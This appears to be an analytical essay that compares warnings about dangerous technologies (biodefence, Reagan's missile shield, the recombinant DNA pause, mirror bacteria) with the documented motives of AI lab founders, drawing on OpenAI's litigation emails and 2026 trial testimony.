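NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects already under suspicion on hold until the agency issued detailed guidance. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Nine days after the policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would leave the country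 less able to respond to outbreaks.

Fear of a pandemic was a reason to fund these experiments and later a reason to ban them. Officials in 2011 pictured a virus in a poultry market, while their successors in 2026 pictured a laboratory accident, though they were not obviously more afraid.

### Reagan's missile shield

Ronald Reagan dreaded nuclear war and disliked relying on deterrence to prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither dared to attack. In 1979, before he was president, Reagan visited the missile-warning command centre in Colorado and asked the commander what they could do if the Soviets fired a single missile at an American city. The commander said they could track it but not stop it. Martin Anderson, an adviser who went with him, later described the visit as the origin of Reagan's interest in missile defence.

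Others encouraged Reagan. Edward Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, was now promoting a laser powered by a nuclear explosion in space that would shoot down missiles. In February 1983 the heads of the armed forces suggested paying more attention to defence. Reagan wrote in his diary that a "super idea" had come out of the meeting, which was to tell the world that America wanted to protect its people instead of avenging them.

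In a televised address on 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His secretary of state had heard about the plan only days earlier. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

*The Day After*, the most famous vivid scenario of the period, came too late to have caused any of this. The television film follows the people of Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear war, and about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen a tape on 10 October, more than six months after his speech. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that America had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

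Supporters of disarmament would have agreed with the second half of that sentence but probably not the first. The film seems to have strengthened both of Reagan's existing beliefs. On 18 November, after a briefing on America's plans for nuclear war, he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a friendlier speech about them. We can't tell from the diary how much of the change the film caused, since he had also read intelligence reports and attended the war briefing in the same few weeks.

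Soviet leaders had reason to fear an American missile shield, because an imperfect shield is most useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose each side has 10,000 warheads and the shield stops 90% of those that reach it. If the Soviets launch all of theirs, 1,000 get through and the United States is destroyed anyway. But if the Americans strike first and destroy 90% of the Soviet warheads on the ground, the Soviets have only 1,000 left to fire back, and 100 get through. This is a nearly pure security dilemma, because Reagan could sincerely want protection and still frighten the Soviets into considering a first strike.

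Reagan tried to solve the problem by promising to share the missile defence technology. When he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously from a country that would not even share its dairy equipment.

At that meeting Reagan and Gorbachev came very close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for that decade. Reagan refused, because he wanted the shield as insurance in case somebody cheated or a madman built a bomb, and they signed nothing. To keep SDI, he gave up a chance to get rid of nuclear weapons, which had been his purpose in proposing it. The chance may have been small, since neither the American military nor America's allies had agreed to abolition, and the Senate might have rejected a treaty.

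Arms control recovered once Gorbachev stopped treating SDI as an obstacle. Andrei Sakharov, a dissident released from internal exile, had argued publicly that the shield would not work and that the Soviets should stop tying other agreements to it. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch.

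The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had cost about $30 billion by 1993 and produced no missile shield. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel had estimated that its laser and particle-beam weapons had to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider using them against missiles.

Politics is the strongest rival explanation. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Congress was resisting a new American missile, the MX. Missile defence let Reagan offer frightened voters something other than a freeze. Some of his officials also saw SDI as a bargaining chip, or as a way to make the Soviets spend money they did not have. The bargaining explanation does not easily account for Reykjavik, where Gorbachev offered concessions about as large as anyone could have imagined and Reagan would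 not trade SDI for them. Real dread of nuclear war explains the refusal better, although a president who only wanted to exhaust the Soviet economy might also have refused.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the virus's genes into people. Berg had no good answer and put off the experiment.

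Two years later other researchers found an easy way to join DNA from different species, known as *recombinant DNA*, and copy it in bacteria. Soon any competent laboratory would be able to do what had worried Pollack. The letter of July 1974, which Berg organised, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where this did not already occur in nature
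- putting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria

It urged caution, but not a halt, for experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria. Its signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the method, so they were asking themselves to stop as well as everyone else.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought the restrictions were a mistake. The others agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match the precautions to the likely danger, using ordinary laboratory practice for some work and sealed rooms for riskier work. They also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

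NIH turned these ideas into rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience made the dangers look smaller. GAO notes that the rules bind only institutions that receive NIH money for this kind of research, though many companies follow them by choice. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards.

Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had respected the pause, although nobody inspected laboratories to make sure. The field was small, a few public agencies provided most of its money, and a scientist who broke the pause would have gained little because no respectable journal would have printed the work.

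The pause also required little sacrifice, which is probably the best rival explanation for why it held. It lasted seven months before Asilomar and covered only some experiments, and no company was yet selling anything made this way. The scientists also had their own interests to protect. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be sued if somebody fell ill, and by making their own rules they might keep Congress from imposing them. The threat of outside control was real, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the riskier research at Harvard and MIT for several months.

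No disaster followed when the work resumed. Watson came to regard the episode as an overreaction, and what biologists now know partly supports him. But if the 1974 letter did overestimate the danger, the mistake delayed a few laboratories by some months. A government that builds hundreds of laboratories in response to a danger it has overestimated would find that decision much harder to undo.

The biologists did have a rival, although they didn't know it. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme and later used genetic engineering in it. It had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspections. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, where Soviet scientists were among the guests. If the Americans had known what was happening in Soviet laboratories, some would surely have argued for continuing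 the forbidden experiments to prepare a defence.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each. DNA, for example, is right-handed. A *mirror organism*, which nobody has made, would be a living cell in which every such molecule had the opposite form.

Biologists wanted to create mirror bacteria. Stephen Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where some 30 biologists and ethicists looked for bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. The same year, the foundation awarded $3 million to researchers who planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

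Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, began funding work on biological threats by Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Ornes reports that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life, and Esvelt began reading about whether it was dangerous.

In December 2024 a large group of scientists published an assessment of the risks from mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and antibodies might not work against a mirror bacterium. Antibiotics might also fail, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. If it escaped, it could in principle spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it. The group concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms without strong evidence that they were safe. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland,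 2026) describes this as a warning of an existential risk to humanity.

Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the signatories included recipients of the 2019 grant. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had hoped to help create mirror life, now opposed it. This is unusually good evidence about the effect of a warning, because the grant records what some of the builders meant to do before they had thought through the catastrophe. Some of them explained in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they passionately defended scientific freedom and did not call for a ban lightly.

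The scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria considered protective systems but found none they trusted. One idea was to create mirror viruses that would infect the bacteria. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that none of the group had thought of a countermeasure "effective enough to save the biosphere". A well-meaning team that built mirror bacteria before a careless one did would have gained no defence by doing so.

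That could change if a government believed that an enemy was building mirror bacteria. Its defence ministry might well want its own to test drugs and vaccines on, which is roughly how the United States acquired so much anthrax.

Some biologists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also questioned the value of raising an alarm so early. An early alarm has a clear advantage, however, because nobody yet has a factory, a weapon or a share price that depends on ignoring it.

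Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that by July 2026 no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism, and that experts thought it would take another 10 to 30 years. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, thinks it is nearer. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) said in February that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. This may be compatible with Ireland's account, since laboratories are making mirror versions of some of the parts a cell would need, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

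Those parts make it hard to decide where research should stop. Mirror proteins can last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rate the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from mirror life that can reproduce as extraordinarily high, according to a summary of their brief by the United Nations University (UNU). Yet progress on the molecules also makes a mirror organism easier to build. At a 2026 panel, Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

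A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal money cannot support. In September 2026, Huxiu reported that no government had yet formally outlawed the work. A private company could therefore still try it in the United States. Glass told Noema he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that was perfectly safe and contained.

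Checking on such a company would be difficult. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Such a test could help spot an escape, but by then a halt would already have failed.

The warning about mirror bacteria, like the one about recombinant DNA, may have succeeded because researchers had to give up so little to follow it. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and the people working towards them could move to neighbouring fields without losing their careers. A stronger test of the warning will come when someone is close to making them and expects to make money from it.

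### Four features compared

The table sets the outcomes beside four features that might explain them. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| Feature | Biodefence after 2001 | SDI | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people believe they had a rival? | Yes, terrorists and hostile states | Yes, the Soviet Union | No | No, so far |
| Did danger and protection use the same technology? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, but no protection looked adequate |
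| Were those warned the builders? | Mostly not | No | Yes | Yes, many of them |
| Could anyone check a halt? | Hardly | Missiles yes, laboratory research no | Only informally | Only informally |
| What happened? | Expansion, with stricter rules on access | Expansion, then arms control | A short halt, then rules | A halt that has held so far |

Of the four cases, only the two protective projects, and neither of the halts, began with an enemy in mind. The belief in a rival mattered, whether or not it was accurate. The biologists of 1974 had a Soviet rival they knew nothing about, and the sender of the anthrax letters was probably an American.

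The response may instead have depended on whether the people warned were doing the dangerous work themselves, which fits the cases equally well. Berg and Adamala could stop the dangerous work by stopping their own. Reagan could not stop Soviet missiles that way, but he could order a shield. Because the two features go together in all four cases, we cannot tell from them which one mattered, or whether both did.

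Shared technology made biodefence dangerous, since defenders had to keep and handle the microbes they feared, but it doesn't distinguish the work that went ahead from the work that stopped. Whether anyone thought the dangerous thing would protect them may matter more. Officials expected anthrax research to produce vaccines, but nobody expected mirror bacteria to provide a defence against mirror bacteria.

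Whether a halt could be checked does not correspond to whether work stopped. Both halts in biology rested on trust, while the agreement with the best inspections was between the two governments that trusted each other least. Inspection may be needed only where people fear a rival, since biologists who thought they were among colleagues managed without it.

Four cases are far too few to establish any of this. Suppose that none of the features had anything to do with the outcomes, and that a coin toss had decided each entry in the table. The chance that at least one feature would still match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, is

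1 − (7/8)^4 ≈ 41%

The cases are also not a random sample. They are well known because something happened, and a warning that everybody ignored leaves much less of a record. Other differences between the cases match the outcomes as well as the presence of a rival does. Both halts came before there was an industry and required people to give up little, while both protective projects had money and a frightened public behind them. The differences in the table that seem to be due to rivals might be due entirely to how much people had to give up by stopping.

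AI developers also combine two features that none of these cases has together. They are building the technology and have heard the warning themselves, as Berg had, and they believe they have a rival, as Reagan did. The atomic physicists were in the same position in 1940, and they built the bomb. The bird flu researchers were in a similar position, if nature counts as a rival, and they paused their work for a year before resuming it.

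## What AI founders said about why they built

Most of the atomic physicists explained their motives in memoirs and interviews, long after building the bomb. The record is better for OpenAI's founders, because Elon Musk, one of them, sued the company in 2024 and the case made public many emails they had sent each other since 2015.

Private emails from the time of a decision are the best evidence of why people made it, because the writers did not yet know how it would turn out or that a court would read their words. But people also write emails to persuade each other. Sworn testimony is the next best evidence, because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can test a witness's story. However, the founders who testified in 2026 were describing decisions up to eleven years old, with billions of dollars at stake. Essays and interviews published after a company has succeeded are the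 weakest evidence, although for some founders little else is available. An admission that embarrasses the speaker deserves extra weight in any of these sources.

The trial did not establish anyone's motives. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk vowed to appeal.

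### Building before there was a race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build it as soon as possible. By his account, he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. Over the next few years he came to think that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have goals that would lead it to kill everyone. He wrote this account years afterwards, but he admits a serious mistake in it, which makes it easier to believe.

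Yudkowsky was not yet afraid when he started the institute, so fear can't explain why he did. When he became afraid, the institute still planned to build a superintelligence, but first it would work out how to make one friendly to people. He concluded only much later that everyone should stop trying to build one.

DeepMind's founders had ties to the same circle. Shane Legg, one of the three, had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch, and in his 2008 doctoral thesis he had asked whether building superintelligent machines was a good idea. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million.

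In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted anyone had a good estimate. He thought researchers could not say much about safety until they had a concrete idea of how such a system would work. This view is nearly a reason to build one, although people can study a design without building it.

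Legg, who co-founded OpenAI's main rival, DeepMind, also thought that spreading the alarm might backfire by speeding up AI development. Four years before OpenAI was founded, he said that an arms race could result if large companies or governments began to "secretly panic".

Fear of a rival hardly explains DeepMind's own founding, because few people were interested in AGI in 2010 and its founders had almost nobody to pre-empt. Legg feared the technology no matter who built it, which in the builder's comparison is a reason to stay out. Metz and colleagues report that the founders thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building something he considered dangerous, because he expected huge benefits and wanted to "mitigate the downsides". Hope of benefits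 and scientific curiosity seem to explain the company's existence better than fear does, though fear may explain its founders' interest in safety rules.

About two years after meeting Thiel, Hassabis had lunch with Musk at SpaceX. Musk said he planned to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he had not thought of that danger, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

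Musk responded to a one-sentence scenario by buying a stake in an AI company. This is the closest example in the founders' history of a vivid scenario changing what someone did. However, journalists published the story a decade later, and investing in a company is a much smaller step than founding one.

### OpenAI's first year

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and Musk had both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes in some detail how an AI might take over.

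Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, from the court file, an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

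This email is the closest anyone has come to a dated document showing a founder's reasons before the decision. In the terms of the builder's comparison, Altman put the chance of a successful halt (t) near zero and assumed that Google was the alternative. He did not say why Google would be worse, mention extinction, describe any scenario, or ask whether a second project would make the first one hurry. He was also pitching to a rich man who had publicly called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so he may have chosen the argument to suit his reader.

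A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The aim was to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern the project and decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. Altman had also been preparing a public letter about regulation, and he suggested holding it back until the project was under way. Musk replied that he agreed with all of Altman's proposals.

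Somebody who thought regulation might prevent a catastrophe had a reason to send the letter before starting to build AI. Altman may have expected the letter to carry more weight if its author was already building AI. But the delay fits his first email, in which he dismissed the idea of stopping AI in one sentence.

Fortune (2026) reports that Musk told the court his worries about AI had crystallised in a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his account of the exchange. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", Musk testified.

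The dates don't fit Musk's story. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two guests, place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. By then Altman had proposed the project and Musk had agreed to the plan by email. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit the emails but not the guests' accounts. The two men may well have argued about it more than once. Either way, Musk apparently compressed a longer history into one anecdote, which nobody could have checked without the emails.

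The emails also complicate Musk's testimony about money. According to Quartz (2026), he testified, "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to". But in November 2015 he had told Altman that it was probably better to have a standard company with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI (2024) chose to publish that email in its own defence, but Musk did write it.

Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement in December 2015, someone warned Musk that its plan to publish AI research openly might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the warning to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, agreed that if AI could suddenly become far more powerful, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to succeeding, but that sharing everything was good for recruitment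 in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup", and the whole discussion took less than an hour. The founders had evidently understood that their own work could add to the danger.

They worried much more about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote that the chance of DeepMind succeeding within two or three years was probably above 10%. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible for someone who only wants to win a market, but a builder deciding whether its own entry makes the world safer would then overestimate q, the danger from staying out, and be more inclined to build.

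Two days later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked Musk how much to pay new researchers. Musk told him to offer more. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", he wrote, and it would be really bad news if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The immediate effect was that OpenAI spent more to compete. This private message is good evidence that fear of a rival affected the pace of the work, though OpenAI already existed by then.

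### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computers. On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan that included the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Gregory points out in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that less than a week later Musk urged a meeting of American governors to regulate AI before it was too late. A person could sincerely ask for rules while trying to win until they arrived, but Musk told the governors only about the danger.

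China first came up on 21 July, when Musk forwarded a news article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took "to obtain what we develop" and that this was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and listed three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company, and eventually a government project.

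The word "another" fits what Musk had said at a meeting eight days earlier, that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. China seems to have strengthened a case he was already making. OpenAI would also create the danger he described, since China could steal only what somebody had developed. In the builder's comparison, theft raises p, the danger from entering, but Musk and Brockman treated it as a reason to expand.

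The founders then negotiated over who would control the new company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to shrink to about 25% as the board grew. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract to guarantee this, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said maybe it should pass to his children.

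On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. They admitted that they had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing Musk, and that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success" because doing so had seemed arrogant.

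Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman committed to stay. Their email had applied his own argument to him. If the danger is that one person might control AGI, a rival who takes control to prevent that has not removed it. Sutskever and Brockman had something to gain from saying so, since they were bargaining over shares and jobs, but they also risked losing their largest donor.

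At the trial, Altman gave the same reason for founding the company: "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (quoted in Click2Houston, 2026). The email shows that his co-founders were making this argument in 2017, so he did not invent it for the court, but it isn't evidence that he held this view in 2015, when he proposed a governing group of five.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He had just told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that Tesla was the only realistic way to compete. Andrej Karpathy, who then worked at Tesla, had warned him that an outmatched lab might be making things worse by publishing its research, because Google could immediately copy its discoveries. Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and raising more money, and did not suggest closing the lab.

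### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models. Metz and colleagues, citing five people familiar with the matter, report that he was unhappy about OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft because he thought it made the lab too commercial. He and others asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic to build AI under very tight controls. Two years later it accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

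Amodei gave a different account in 2024, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was false that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people one trusted and pursue one's own. Anthropic's founding emails, unlike OpenAI's, do not seem to be public, so there is little to check either account against. Both accounts suggest that the founders distrusted OpenAI's leadership more than they feared a sudden new catastrophe scenario.

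Amodei's reasons for entering the field are older and have more to do with AI's benefits. He has said in interviews that he moved from physics to biology after his father died in 2006 of an illness that became curable for most patients a few years later. He turned to AI because biology seemed too complicated for people to work out unaided. In 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote a widely read paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. It shows he was concerned about safety five years before he had a company to defend, though it dealt with practical problems, such as cleaning robots knocking things over, rather than the end of the world.

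Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause their most powerful AI systems for six months. He said publicly that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. In a May email about Twitter's unpaid bills, he said xAI's work would greatly benefit Twitter, which needed better technology for recommending posts. The email shows that xAI had an ordinary commercial use from the start, though one wouldn't expect a message about bills to discuss extinction.

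Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). He may also have been motivated by resentment. In October 2022 he complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", and Altman testified that he thought Musk was jealous.

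Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to make safe superintelligence its only product and to shield the work from commercial pressure. He also testified to a more personal concern about OpenAI. He spent about a year collecting evidence for its board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Safe Superintelligence's announcement was a recruiting document as well as a statement of purpose. In 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract talented people.

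### Three different fears

The founders feared that AI would escape human control, that the wrong person would control it, and that a rival country would get it first. These fears appear in different sources.

| Fear | Private records | Public statements and testimony |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | One short exchange in January 2016 | Legg's 2011 interview, Altman's 2015 blog, Musk's testimony |
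| The wrong person controls AI | Altman's first email, Musk's messages about DeepMind, the 2017 negotiations | Altman's testimony |
| A rival country gets AI first | One exchange in July 2017 | Amodei's essays, OpenAI's 2024 statement that America must keep its lead |

In private, OpenAI's founders wrote mostly about people who worried them, first Larry Page, then Demis Hassabis, then Elon Musk. In public, they and other founders talked more about AI itself, and later about China.

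The emails may exaggerate this difference. Lawyers chose them for a case about control and money, and several are partly redacted. If the founders agreed that a superintelligence might escape control, they also had little need to argue about it, whereas they disagreed sharply over who should be in charge. The private records come almost entirely from OpenAI, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's founders wrote to each other about the same things.

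The difference still matters for the claim that catastrophe scenarios lead people to build, because someone who fears that the technology will have the wrong owner has an easy remedy, which is to own it themselves. The fear that dominates the private emails is also the hardest of the three to tell apart from ambition.

### Ambition, money, curiosity and hope

Critics think the founders built AI only out of ambition. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance organisation, doubted that love of humanity was the motive. "It's power", he said in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk for hours and similarly implied that he worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge.

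Private evidence for this view concerns Altman as well as Musk. In the September 2017 email, Sutskever told Altman that he and Brockman could not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" he asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" These doubts are more telling than an outsider's criticism because they came from colleagues who knew Altman well and still wanted to work with him. But Sutskever was asking a question, and the published emails don't contain a direct answer.

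Money is a poor explanation for the founding of OpenAI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google before joining. OpenAI's standard first offer was a salary of $175,000. He could afford the cut, since he was one of two students who had joined Google with Geoffrey Hinton in a $44 million deal, but few people give up that much for a worse-paid job. DeepMind's founders also passed up money. They sold to Google even though Facebook offered them a bigger payout, because Facebook would not accept a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI.

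By 2017 money had become more important. In the same email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever admitted that he and Brockman had let the prospect of financial returns influence them, and had neglected control because they thought their shares were good enough. Brockman wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) dates the entry to September 2017. Sherwood News dates it to 21 August 2018, but the earlier date is more plausible because Brockman was wondering how to get free of Musk, who had left the board by August 2018. Brockman also wrote that Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" as well as "the economics", so money was not his only concern. His shares are now worth about $30 billion, and Sutskever's about $7 billion.

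Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports his testimony that a for-profit company was the only way to raise the money that safe and powerful AI required. This could be both true and convenient. It does mean that the founders' goal of building powerful AI first had changed which corporate structures they would consider, because a lab that wasn't trying to keep up with Google would have needed far less money.

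Curiosity is most visible at DeepMind, whose founders wanted to understand intelligence when the field was unfashionable and badly funded. Hassabis disliked spending his time raising money. *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, argues that by selling to Google he chose to be a scientist rather than Ender, the boy in a science fiction novel who saves humanity by commanding its fleet. If so, he gave up control to keep doing research, which someone who mainly wanted power would have been reluctant to do. He also gave up the independence that he had told employees was the best way to keep the technology from becoming dangerous. Fear for the world's safety therefore does not explain the sale well either, although the conditions he attached to it suggest that he was thinking about safety.

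The hope of benefits probably matters more than critics acknowledge. Amodei, Suleyman and Hassabis have all given it as a reason for building AI, and for Amodei it seems to have come before his fear of catastrophe. A founder who expects large enough benefits does not need a catastrophe scenario to justify building. In that case, the scenario may affect how they build or how they describe their work to others.

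### What fear and ambition predict

Founders who acted mainly out of fear should have tried to improve or join the safest existing lab before starting another, and should have accepted limits on their own power. Ambitious founders should have wanted their own organisation and held on to control. What they did was mixed:

| Founder | Before starting the company | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Legg | Had almost no similar lab to join | Sold DeepMind with safety conditions attached |
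| Altman | Proposed a new lab within his own incubator | Competed with Musk to be chief executive |
| Musk | Invested in DeepMind and sat on its ethics board | Sought control of OpenAI, left, and founded xAI |
| Amodei | Worked at Google and OpenAI, and tried to have Altman removed | Runs Anthropic |
| Sutskever | Worked at Google and OpenAI, and voted to remove Altman | Runs Safe Superintelligence |

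Amodei and Sutskever did try to change an existing lab first, which fits fear better than ambition as a motive. Musk did too, up to a point. DeepMind's ethics board held its first meeting at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, when he was already planning OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind by then, and he may reasonably have thought the board would have no real power. But he had a position close to the lab that frightened him, and he chose to fund a competitor. Metz and colleagues mention that his investment in DeepMind had broken his own rule against putting money into companies he did not run.

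Sutskever's choice can be compared with that of Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence with him. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within two weeks. Sutskever announced his own company in June. The two men had the same job, knew the same things about OpenAI, and left at the same time, so a difference in how much they feared AI probably doesn't explain why they chose differently. Sutskever was much more famous and could raise money easily. He may also have disapproved of Anthropic selling products, which his new company promised not to do until it had built a superintelligence.

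The table includes only founders, so it omits Leike, as well as people who were frightened by AI and went into government, took a safety job at someone else's lab or left the field. Any list limited to founders will make it look as though fear leads people to found companies.

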